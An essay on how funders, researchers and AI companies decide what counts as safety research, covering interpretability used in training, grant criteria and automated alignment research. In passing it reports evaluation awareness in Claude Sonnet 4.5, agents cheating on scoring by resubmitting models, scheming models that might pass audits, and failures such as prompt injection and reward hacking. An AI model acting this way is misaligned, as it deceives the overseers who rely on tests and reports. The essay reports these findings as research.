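Early in 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire set out a plan for using interpretability to control what models learn in training, in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. A model learns everything that a training example implies, so a maths solution written in pirate slang makes it better at maths but also makes it talk like a pirate. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to break the change that training would make into labelled features, some about arithmetic and some about pirates. A person or another model could then choose which features the model learns.

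Deleting the pirate features from the change fails because the model expresses the same thing another way. Goodfire says that other algorithms avoid this problem, though so far they work mainly on fairly simple behaviour.

Goodfire expects the same method to help with both alignment and efficiency. A developer could block unwanted lessons, such as the malevolence that spread from training on insecure code. They could also turn a sentence of written feedback directly into changes to the model, so that training would need fewer examples. Together, these uses would make the alignment tax negative. To meet the 2022 criterion, Goodfire would also have to show that the method improved control more than the efficiency gain alone would have, and its essay includes no such measurement.

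The first demonstration was *Features as Rewards* (2026), which aims to reduce *hallucinations*, the false statements that models present as fact. Checking facts with another language model is slow, and the checker's confidence can be unreliable. So Goodfire trained a probe to estimate from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and used the estimate as the reward in reinforcement learning. The probe read a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training couldn't earn reward by changing its own activations, though it could still learn wording that led the probe to a wrong estimate.

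Goodfire reports fewer hallucinations and no side effects on other abilities. The probe still worked as a monitor on the finished model, and using it with more computing power improved the answers further. Whether Hendrycks and Mazeika would call this safety research depends on whether the model became better calibrated, making fewer claims when unsure, or just more accurate.

Critics worried more about losing the probe as a test. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026) repeats a common warning that training against any interpretability technique eventually degrades it, much as rewarding acceptable-looking steps can make a chain of thought less informative. The post leaves open whether Goodfire's method avoids this problem. Goodfire's results are encouraging, but they come from the company itself and concern factual errors, which are much less likely than deception to involve hiding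 anything from a detector.

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) replies that this is normal safety research, that it might turn out to be very helpful, and that the technique would be too hard to fit into leading companies' training methods to pose an immediate risk. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay thought this missed the point. The commenter objected to Goodfire being paid to help leading companies use the technique, because safety researchers need interpretability as a *held-out test*, which is more informative because it played no part in training.

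Goodfire proposes training with tools that take few resources and testing with different tools that take more. It acknowledges that most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, which limits how independent the tests can be. If training made the tests less reliable, the model's safety score would rise, and the formula for differential progress would count the damage as progress.

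### Judging interpretability by what it can do

The Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda also moved towards practical uses. It had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely, but in December 2025 its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* said progress had been disappointing. The team now picks a problem that matters for safety, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

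Its main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The vector itself might have carried some misaligned concepts, though DeepMind thinks this unlikely. Interpretability here improved the measurement of safety without making the model safer or more capable. A commenter asked whether Anthropic had considered steering the model the other way after release, so that it always believed it was being tested.

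Researchers can at least measure the effect of interpretability work when they test it on a specific task. DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and learned little from making them reconstruct activations more accurately. It learned more by testing them on tasks, where the autoencoders mostly failed to make probes more reliable on unfamiliar data.

A task chosen to test understanding can also help people build better models. In a project that Nanda's team supervised, researchers let an ordinary language model write an answer and used a reasoning model only to decide when the ordinary model should backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. This suggests that reasoning training largely teaches a model when to use skills it already has, which is as useful to a company that wants to make that training cheaper as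 it is to researchers studying how reasoning models work.

Other interpretability researchers defended the older goal. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI pointed to steady progress in finding simple, faithful explanations of parts of networks, and argued that real understanding makes it easier to work out what has gone wrong. Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) drew on the history of Venetian glassmaking to defend the same goal. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) warns that pursuing a chosen metric crowds out understanding.

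Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, objected to planning research around its expected impact. He wrote that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had developed the theories.

### Ngo's objection to sorting research by its effects

Ngo had already applied this doubt to safety research in *Defining alignment research* (2024). He argues that the terms "alignment" and "capabilities" are useful for describing the properties of AI systems but confusing for classifying research.

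His first reason is that important discoveries spread in unforeseen ways. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars found laws that also govern objects on Earth. Ngo expects breakthroughs in understanding neural networks to be similarly useful for many purposes. For example, methods for extracting knowledge from a model could expose deception, or could let people use what AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, has learned about proteins.

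Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Someone who thinks alignment is extremely difficult may consider most existing work useless or harmful, while Christiano defends RLHF. Researchers would still disagree even if they knew exactly what a project would lead to.

Finally, Ngo thinks most machine-learning work is neither alignment nor capabilities research. He calls it *applications research*, because it improves performance on narrow tasks in ways that are unlikely to carry over to others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 10,000 machine-learning researchers, of whom 1,000 advance general capabilities and 300 work on safety. Safety researchers are then 3% as numerous as the whole field but 30% as numerous as the researchers advancing general capabilities, so safety looks less neglected when compared with the smaller group. The side effects of safety research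 could also matter more than Christiano estimated, if his figure for AI researchers included people doing applications research.

These arguments show that forecasts for single projects are unreliable. They don't show that all kinds of research have the same effects on average, and Ngo doesn't claim that they do. He proposes to prioritise research by two features that people can see before any results arrive:

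- *Worst-case focus.* Most machine learning improves average performance, whereas alignment researchers worry about rare misbehaviour, especially when a system expects nobody to notice. Computer security is similar, in that ordinary software engineering could include it but rarely does unless some team makes it a priority.
- *Understanding cognition.* Ngo prefers research on what goes on inside a model to research that only describes its behaviour. He compares today's field to psychology in the 1950s, when behaviourists thought that mental states were beyond scientific study.

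Combining them gives a grid, with his examples:

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Training larger models | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| Science of behaviour | Study of training algorithms | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Science of cognition | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

*AI control* means preventing a system from doing serious harm even if it tries to. *Agent foundations* is the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals. Ngo defines alignment research as work near the bottom right and capabilities research as work near the top left, with a spectrum between them.

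### Does the grid avoid the problem?

With the grid, researchers don't have to guess who will read their papers. Anthropic's induction-heads paper counted as mechanistic interpretability when it came out and still did after H3. But for the same reason, the grid can't show any harm the paper did.

Ngo lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work on agent foundations among the research that might advance capabilities, and notes that the institute kept it secret for that reason. Yet this work falls in the corner of the grid that defines alignment research. Goodfire's probes are hard to place on the grid. They depend on a model's internal representations, which suggests the bottom row, but Goodfire used them to lower an average error rate, which suggests the left-hand column. Someone else could use the same probe to look for rare deception, so its place depends on how it is used.

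The grid can also classify work differently from the 2022 criterion. Calibrating a finished model is in the same cell as training larger models because both are engineering that improves average performance, but calibration can add safety without adding capability.

Ngo prefers the bottom-right corner because of its likely effects, given that companies already have strong reasons to improve average performance. The grid therefore still relies on forecasts, but it requires one for each kind of research instead of one for each project. This is an improvement where errors about individual projects cancel out, but a mistake about a whole kind of research misdirects everyone who follows the rule.

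Researchers also disagreed about those broader forecasts in their replies to DeepMind's essay. Ngo wrote that agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability were nearly the only parts of AI safety that seemed "robustly good" to him, and that he was unsure whether RLHF, tests of dangerous capabilities or most governance work did more good than harm. Rohin Shah of DeepMind was more confident in the engineering work, which he thought would, taken together, reduce risk substantially. He also thought any community within AI safety, including the scientists, had at least a 10% chance of making things worse.

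Another commenter asked whether curiosity about deep truths had produced dangerous AI. Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand cognition, and that deep learning researchers had put this aside in favour of measurable results. He admitted that it's easy to find evidence for such a theory in hindsight.

A later reviewer of Ngo's post kept the general idea but changed the axes. The reviewer would replace the distinction between cognition and behaviour with one between research that explains a mechanism and research that records a trend, since someone can adjust a model's internals without understanding why the scores went up. The reviewer would also replace the distinction between worst and average cases with the question of whether a method still works when a single failure is unacceptable, because "average" depends on which situations people average over, and rare failures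 can have systematic causes. The reviewer also wanted research to be mathematically precise, and to cover the human side of alignment, because people are confused about their own preferences.

The reviewer's best argument is that deep, robust understanding would help both alignment and capability, but without it people can still build more capable systems and probably can't align them. A shallow method may therefore be enough for capability but not for alignment. This is close to the default trend, since companies will pursue shallow methods anyway. The argument doesn't establish how much a particular discovery will speed them up in the meantime.

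### Whether to publish

Researchers could limit who sees a discovery even if nobody can tell in advance whether it will help safety more than capability. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023) partly because of worry about the H3 architecture, and they collected other researchers' opinions for it.

They recommend *differential publishing*, which means publishing work widely if it has little potential to increase capability, and sharing it first with a few trusted people and organisations if it has a lot. Understanding a system usually makes it easier to improve, and they expect better interpretability tools to help alignment and capability roughly in proportion. The field may therefore have had little effect on capability so far only because its tools are weak. They also think a handful of publications will cause most of the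 good or harm, so five harmless minor papers are weak evidence that the next major one will be harmless.

One contributor went further and thought proper alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without training, that was about as good as GPT-2, a model from 2019. Since today's architectures came mostly from guesswork, anyone who understood models that well could probably improve them enormously.

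Nanda wanted a large field that included academics and people who are excited about capabilities. He argued that researchers can't track the indirect effects of every finding and may end up paralysed if they try. He would ask instead whether a result directly helps a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding. He thought the choice of project mattered more than the choice to publish, and told newcomers to worry less, since a first project is unlikely to advance capabilities by accident. Stephen Casper, another researcher in the field, observed that making a model more interpretable often makes it less capable, which is a reason to publish such methods. He would often prefer not to do work that is too dangerous to share.

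Critics replied that publication attracts both safety and capabilities researchers. One admired Anthropic's work on transformer circuits but thought that publishing it had probably done harm, because Hyena's designers had drawn on the same line of research. This critic preferred to recruit through invitation-only workshops. A commenter on the H3 case study thought interpretability research was harmful overall, because many more people work on capabilities and capabilities problems are easier. Someone replied that if a problem is easy because it has many solutions, one more solution adds little, whereas a single workable approach to a hard problem may be very valuable. One could defend the induction-heads paper in the same way, since architects had other ways to improve their designs.

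Differential publishing depends on identifying dangerous papers before they are published. That would have been hard with the induction-heads paper, which described how existing models work and didn't propose a new one. A rule that restricted only deep insights would also have missed most of the interpretability tools now starting to be used in training. Probes and steering vectors are simple and have been public for years, and the vector that worked on Sonnet 4.5 came from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

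Researchers who keep their findings secret also need a group in which to share them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would, if he could coordinate everyone, create a large interpretability community that shared its work internally and promised not to use it to advance capabilities. No such community existed when he wrote. When someone asked the critic of the circuits work how a closed group would operate outside a single organisation, the critic had no good answer, particularly for independent researchers. A company can share a finding with its own staff and keep it from competitors, but an independent researcher who holds back a result may have nobody to discuss it with.

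## How funders and laboratories decide what counts

Researchers deciding whether to publish a finding can only guess what it will lead to. Funders have to choose among applications before anyone has found anything, and most publish the rules they use. AI companies make similar decisions when they divide up their computing power, but they explain much less.

### A clause about by-products

The rule closest to the 2022 proposal comes from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a public funder of academic research. In 2023, NSF ran a $20 million call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, jointly with the philanthropic organisations Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The call covered any system with a machine-learning component, such as a driverless car, but excluded projects that raise safety "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics unrelated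 to safety".

Suppose one team trains a driving system on ten times as much data and finds that it hits fewer pedestrians. That project is out of scope because the safety comes from better driving. Another team builds an alarm for unfamiliar road conditions and also releases software that halves the cost of training any vision model. This project is still in scope, despite its large capabilities externality, because the alarm's benefit doesn't depend on better performance.

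A LessWrong announcement, *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, said that work with high capabilities externalities was explicitly out of scope. This goes further than NSF's clause, which, like question 14 on the X-Risk Sheet, concerns how a project makes a system safer. The clause does not limit how much capability the project adds.

The phrase "unrelated to safety" is also ambiguous. When a system reads X-rays, a missed tumour is both an error and a danger to the patient, so an applicant could call accuracy a safety metric.

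NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. Adversarial training, which Hendrycks and Mazeika cite as an example of work that reduces risk, would therefore have been a poor fit for this call.

Applicants had to define safety in plain English, list the conditions under which it would hold and plan how to test it. NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked these sections. It didn't require applicants to estimate their project's effect on ordinary performance, so reviewers applying the exclusion had to rely largely on the applicant's description. NSF later announced $10.9 million of awards under the programme.

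### Asking what would happen anyway

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered a larger sum in its *Request for Proposals* (2025), about $40 million for work in 21 areas. The call had no general rule about relative gains, but some of the rules for particular areas depended on a forecast of what companies would fix or build without help.

The clearest case is in Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide to those areas. For research on jailbreaks and unintended misbehaviour, applicants had to study *competent* violations, in which a model pursues a forbidden goal effectively. An agent that overspends and then alters the records to hide it meets this standard, while one that books a flight for the wrong day has only made a mistake. Open Philanthropy excluded mistakes because it expected them to become rarer as developers made models more capable, though it admitted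 that the two categories were not sharply distinct.

In another area, Open Philanthropy wanted small models that do most of their reasoning in writing, where people can read it. Proposals had to go further than companies already had reason to go, and to widen the gap between a model's performance with and without a chain of thought. These invented scores show what that rule rewards:

| Model | Score without written reasoning | Score with written reasoning | Gap |
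|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Larger model | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Model trained to rely on written reasoning | 20 | 75 | 55 |

The larger model has the highest scores but gets no credit. The third model gains 15 points of capability when it can reason in writing. That gain would break a rule against externalities, but the model qualifies because more of its ability depends on reasoning that people can inspect. This test is close to measuring the gain beyond the default trend, with the gap as the safety score.

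Open Philanthropy's guide for interpretability applicants required them to test their tools against the strongest alternatives, including methods that don't look inside the model. The guide cites an attempt to reduce a model's bias by steering its internal features, which worked no better than a well-written prompt. A probe that detects lies therefore has to beat a language model prompted to look for them, or improve the results when combined with it. This rule stops applicants from claiming credit for a benefit that a simpler method would have provided, but a tool could meet it and still speed up capabilities.

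The same guide suggests using interpretability to draw out a model's full abilities during tests for dangerous capabilities. It notes that strong versions of this method could improve the model itself, for example by removing "noise" from its parameters. The suggestion makes sense as safety research because evaluators need to know the most a model can do, but a company could use the same method to improve its product.

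Open Philanthropy hoped its funding would help progress in safety keep pace with progress in capabilities. This goal is milder than that of Muehlhauser and Salamon, who wanted safety to get ahead. It also applies to the field as a whole, so a funder can pursue it without checking whether each grant improves the balance.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) applies another version of the question in its Challenge Fund, which gives grants of £50,000 to £200,000. AISI wants to fund research that would not happen without the money. Economists call this additionality, and a project can have it without making differential progress. Suppose a university team can't afford to study factual errors in chatbots without a grant. The research is additional, but if the next generation of models would make those errors disappear anyway, the grant has achieved little.

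### Relevance and evidence

AISI also leads the Alignment Project, which began with £15 million in July 2025. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria for the first stage: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver. None concerns side effects on capability. The project also offers investment from private funders for commercial alignment products, and this investment should favour methods with a low or negative alignment tax.

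One practical reason for such simple criteria is the number of applications. AISI received more than 800, each describing the problem in at most 500 words, and invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals. The published timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the first decisions, which was too little time to estimate a default trend for every project. Such estimates would have been more realistic at the next stage, when each shortlisted team had about four weeks to develop its proposal with an adviser.

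Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, puts more weight on evidence. In its 2026 call, which can provide $5 million or more per project, it wants a plausible argument that the work will meaningfully reduce risks from leading AI systems. It warns that proposals for benchmarks will struggle without a credible argument for their *validity*. *Construct validity* means a test measures what it claims to measure, and *predictive validity* means its results forecast behaviour in real use.

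Checking a benchmark's validity can rule out some of the same benchmarks as the differential test. If a benchmark is presented as a measure of resistance to bias but mostly measures reading comprehension, it lacks construct validity, and showing this doesn't require calculating how its scores change with general capability. But a benchmark of dangerous biological knowledge may measure exactly what it is meant to and still fail the differential test, because its scores rise almost in step with general capability.

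Schmidt Sciences is also willing to fund some of the missing measurements. The research agenda behind its call, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), includes the question of how risky properties change with a model's size, the computing power it uses when answering, and the tools around it. Answers would help supply the slope k that most safety papers lack. Another question is whether a model with a richer understanding of the world becomes more robust or mainly gets better at evading constraints, in other words, whether k is positive or negative.

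Some funders decide what counts as safety research by subject. The Cooperative AI Foundation, in a call about the safety of systems with many AI agents, excludes tools whose main purpose is to help people negotiate with one another. Reviewers can apply that rule quickly, but it doesn't help them judge whether an eligible project advances capabilities.

The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, went further in SafeBench, a competition for new safety benchmarks launched in March 2024. It wanted to encourage safety without general advances in capability, so entries had to separate the two clearly. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, nearly a hundred entries competed for eight prizes worth $250,000 in total. The judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy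 the measurements were to evaluate.

| Funder and call | Relative gains | Relevance to safety | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, 2023 | Partly: excludes safety that is mainly a by-product of performance | Required | Precise definition of safety and a plan to test it |
| Center for AI Safety, SafeBench | Partly: entries must separate safety from capabilities | Four areas | Clear measurements that are easy to evaluate |
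| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | In some areas, through forecasts of what companies will do | 21 priority areas | Strong comparisons or determined attacks, depending on the area |
| AISI, Alignment Project, 2025 | No | Required | Clear objectives, methods and outputs |
| AISI, Challenge Fund | No, but the research must depend on the grant | Required | Clear route to impact |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | No | Required | Argument that the work reduces risk, and validity arguments for benchmarks |

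None of the rules in the table requires applicants to estimate how much their work will raise general capabilities. In most cases this is reasonable, because a proposal describes work that nobody has done, so the changes in safety and capability (ΔS and ΔC) can't be measured yet. SafeBench's judges, however, could examine finished benchmarks. Anyone could have run an entry on a couple of dozen models and calculated its capabilities correlation, as Ren and colleagues did for older benchmarks.

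Grantmakers could collect capability scores after awarding a grant. AISI pays its grantees in arrears as they reach milestones, and asks for a final report. A funder with that arrangement could require any team that changes a model to report the model's scores on a few standard capability tests before and after the change. The scores would come too late to affect the original grant, but they would show which kinds of project tend to have large side effects, and the funder could use that in its next call for proposals.

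### What companies count as safety

A well-known OpenAI commitment shows how easily the definition of safety work can change. In July 2023 the company said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence. It described this as separate from its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. In the summer of 2024, a few months after OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible, its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the entire company. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests could count under Altman's description, though it would not obviously have counted in 2023.

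The base for the percentage matters just as much. Suppose a company has secured 100 units of computing power when it makes such a promise, and uses 1,000 units over the next four years. A fifth of what it had secured is 20 units, only 2% of what it used. Fortune reported in 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received close to the promised amount and that it was unclear how OpenAI meant to calculate the 20%.

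In a 2023 essay on its views about AI safety, Anthropic divided its research into three kinds. *Capabilities* research makes systems generally better at any sort of task. *Alignment capabilities* research develops methods, such as RLHF, for training systems to be helpful, honest and harmless. *Alignment science* tests whether those methods work, and includes interpretability. Anthropic said it generally doesn't publish capabilities research because it doesn't want to speed up AI progress.

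This classifies work by its aim. Anthropic's RLHF experiments improved its largest models on tests without worked examples, so a project can count as alignment capabilities work and still advance capabilities, which the company tries to avoid by withholding capabilities papers. The name "alignment capabilities" at least describes such work accurately. But a publication rule based on aims doesn't settle what to do with a method that was developed for alignment and turns out to be most useful for something else.

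OpenAI's 2018 charter expressed a similar intention to publish less of its research over time, for safety and security reasons, while sharing more work on safety, policy and standards. The charter didn't define safety research.

Google DeepMind seems to restrict publication more for competitive reasons. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. These measures delay capability results, as a differential publishing rule would. But some current and former staff told the newspaper that the company had also become reluctant to release findings that made its Gemini models look worse than rivals. A rule that protects commercial advantage can hold back safety findings too, because they can expose weaknesses in the company's products.

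None of the three companies appears to have published both a total for its safety spending and the rule for what counts toward it. The best-defined figures are for money that companies give away. AISI reports that OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million now available through the Alignment Project. The project has published selection criteria, although each funder may also score proposals by its own. Both sums are tiny compared with what a leading company spends on computing.

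### How much of AI research is safety research?

Published counts of AI safety work differ mainly because they cover different things. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that about 2% of AI papers published between 2017 and 2022, or roughly 30,000, were about safety. It used software to identify papers on safety topics, regardless of who wrote them or why. Stephen McAleese, writing on forums where people discuss existential risk, counted people at organisations that work on such risks from AI, and arrived at about 300 technical researchers in 2022 and about 600 in 2025.

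McAleese's estimate of 300 people and the Georgetown estimate of 30,000 papers can't describe the same activity, since each person would have had to write a hundred papers. Most of the papers must come from people he left out, such as academics who make image classifiers more reliable. Neither estimate is limited to work that improved safety by more than the default trend, and much of the work in both would probably fail that test.

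The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, looked for papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that aimed to make large-scale accidents or misuse less likely. It found about 80 from January 2022 to July 2024, and the largest topic was improving human feedback. Someone who shares Hendrycks's view of RLHF would exclude many of the human feedback papers, while Christiano would keep those that came with an argument about a specific safety problem.

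Inclusion rules can also change a company's share of computing power. Imagine a company that divides 100 units as follows:

| Work | Units |
|---|---|
| Training larger and better general models | 70 |
| Human feedback on helpfulness | 12 |
| Refusal training | 6 |
| Software that watches for misuse by customers | 5 |
| Research on supervising systems that people can't fully check | 3 |
| Interpretability | 2 |
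| Tests of whether models would sabotage their developers | 2 |

If the company includes everything it calls alignment or safety, the total is 30%. Leaving out helpfulness, which customers would have demanded anyway, lowers it to 18%. Counting research but not the running costs of a safe product leaves 7%. A funder worried that better supervision will also produce better products might count only the last two rows, which total 4%. The company meets a 20% promise only under the broadest of these four rules.

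Calculating safety's share also requires a rule for what the denominator includes, as Ngo's category of applications research implies. On the narrowest count in the example above, safety uses 4% of all computing power, which is equal to about 6% of the amount used for larger general models.

### Gaming the rules

Applicants and companies usually decide whether their own work counts as safety research, and Ren and colleagues list funding among the pressures that produce safetywashing. A more precise rule would leave less room for flattering descriptions, but applicants could then shape their projects to fit it.

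One way is to split a project. Suppose k is 1, and a team plans a more efficient training method together with a new check on dangerous requests. The numbers are again invented:

| Application | Capability change | Safety change | NSF's clause | Rule against externalities | Differential progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole project | +6 | +8 | Out of scope | Fails | +2 |
| Training method only | +6 | +6 | Out of scope | Fails | 0 |
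| Check only | 0 | +2 | In scope | Passes | +2 |

Six of the eight points of safety come from better performance, so the whole project breaks NSF's rule. But the team can apply for a grant for the check alone, pay for the training method some other way, and do the same work. If the funder subtracts the default trend, the team gains nothing by splitting the project, because the differential progress of the two parts adds up to that of the whole. Subtraction has this advantage over both of the simpler rules. Splitting can also be legitimate, because it lets the funder pay only for the part it wants, provided that the grant doesn't also cover the salaries of the people who build the training method.

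A team can also game the subtraction by reporting a capability test that its method doesn't affect, or by estimating k from a set of models that makes it look small. If k in the example were 0.5, the whole project's differential progress would be 5 points instead of 2. A funder can prevent this by choosing its own tests and slope, but applicants would then have a reason to tune their methods to those tests. This is why Schmidt Sciences wants evaluations that stay informative when people deliberately optimise against them.

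A vaguer rule is harder to exploit, because a reviewer can reject a project that meets the rule's wording but not its purpose. It also gives reviewers more power, and two reviewers may treat the same project differently. Open Philanthropy can accept a blurred line between competent and incompetent violations because its staff read each proposal and can question the applicant. The public can't question a company about every project behind a spending figure, so a promise about safety spending needs a more exact definition of safety research than a grant programme does. According to adamk and colleagues, researchers may have to agree on a definition quickly if AI systems begin to automate AI research.

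Companies could make the figures useful without waiting for agreement on a rule by publishing the breakdown along with the total. Readers could use the seven rows in the table above to calculate the share under whichever rule they preferred, and they would notice if a company raised its score by moving a project from one row to another. Competitors would learn something from the breakdown, but rows this broad would reveal little about particular methods. The company would still decide which row each project belongs in, so an outside auditor would need to check a sample.

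## Using AI systems to do safety research

An AI system that can read papers, plan experiments and write code can do so in any branch of machine learning. The same agent could train a model to stop lying or to get better at maths. Building such a system speeds up research, and whether safety or capability gains more depends largely on the work people give it.

Companies already use their models to help build the next ones. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examined whether models could help alignment researchers as much as they help model developers.

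### Ten failures and a score

Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on problems that already have public benchmarks. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix small open models, one kind of failure at a time:

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
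| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that an attacker has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
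| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, trained the model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could read each other's results and reuse each other's code. A monitoring copy of Claude rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

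The score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed:

share closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of its gap to a score of 1. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed, which is the nth root of their product. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 0% of the gaps on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is zero, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero.

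For all ten failures, the best methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. They still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

The check on general capabilities was weaker. It used samples of a few hundred questions from MMLU, GSM8K (maths) and IFEval (following instructions), and rejected a method only if the model's likely range of scores fell entirely below the original model's. IFEval scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The GSM8K score fell by 10 points for the method against reward hacking. These losses passed the check because the samples could reveal only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse in capability but does not show that capability is unchanged. They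 described the methods as "preserving general capability" in the abstract of the original version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and changed this to "largely preserving" in the later version.

Some failures get worse as models become more capable, as sycophancy did in the 2024 audit, so a model that loses ability becomes somewhat safer in these respects by default. The methods therefore deserve somewhat less credit than their scores suggest, but nobody has estimated how steeply these failures increase with capability, which we would need to know to say how much less.

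### Twenty-eight human researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had at least a year's experience in technical safety research and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The team implemented the ideas and scored them in the same way. On all seven failures, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour.

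Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't test their ideas and revise them. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, and a second attempt might have fixed that. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy measurements is usually too high. If 150 methods all closed 50% of the gap and the typical measurement error were five points, the best of them would appear to close about 63%.

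In its summary of the deception results, Anthropic says the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. But the 20% is the average for six people's ideas, and Anthropic says in the same summary that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal.

Chen and colleagues think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. The agents did no better when they started from a human idea, so the most important human contribution in this study was deciding what to measure.

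### Problems without a benchmark

Some companies hope that each generation of AI will help align the next. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a version of this plan.

In the plan from this 2026 paper, copies of one model work with people on alignment techniques for the next model, then estimate the probability that the next model isn't *scheming* (hiding its own goals while appearing cooperative). The plan works only if the first model in the chain isn't scheming, and it relies on each increase in capability being small.

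Chen and colleagues tried one such step. Claude Sonnet 5, which is slightly weaker than Opus 4.8 on a general index of capability, wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had skipped most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a simulated audit of the ten failures. The released model scored 72%, which is a realistic baseline because it reflects the training Anthropic actually did. The agents fell slightly short of that baseline, but they used only about 2,400 training examples and very little human labour. However, a scheming model might also do well on an audit of known failures.

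A monitor found the agents attempting to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

Research without a clear measure of success is harder to automate. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found preliminary evidence, from two case studies, that agents can't yet do open-ended research on their own. It adds that companies may not need such research to speed up AI development. If so, capabilities research could accelerate a great deal while safety problems that nobody knows how to measure would still need human researchers.

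### What companies report about their own research

Companies have published self-reported figures on how much AI contributes to their work in general. According to Tom's Hardware, Google says AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and engineers then approve it. Semafor reported Anthropic's claim in June that Claude writes 80% of the company's code. Writing code is only part of building a leading model, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides into engineering and research.

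Anthropic published a broader index in September. Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it fully autonomously. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and used a separate Claude model of its own to rate how automated they were.

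METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a risk report that Anthropic issued in February. It concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and how the questions were framed.

The figures on computing power are more informative about relative gains. In one week in July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the portion that AI drove. The company cautions that safety research can take a lot of time without much computing. The figures also depend on what Anthropic counted as safety work. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the same computing power as going to safety monitoring, which is narrower than safety research.

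### How much safety work is enough?

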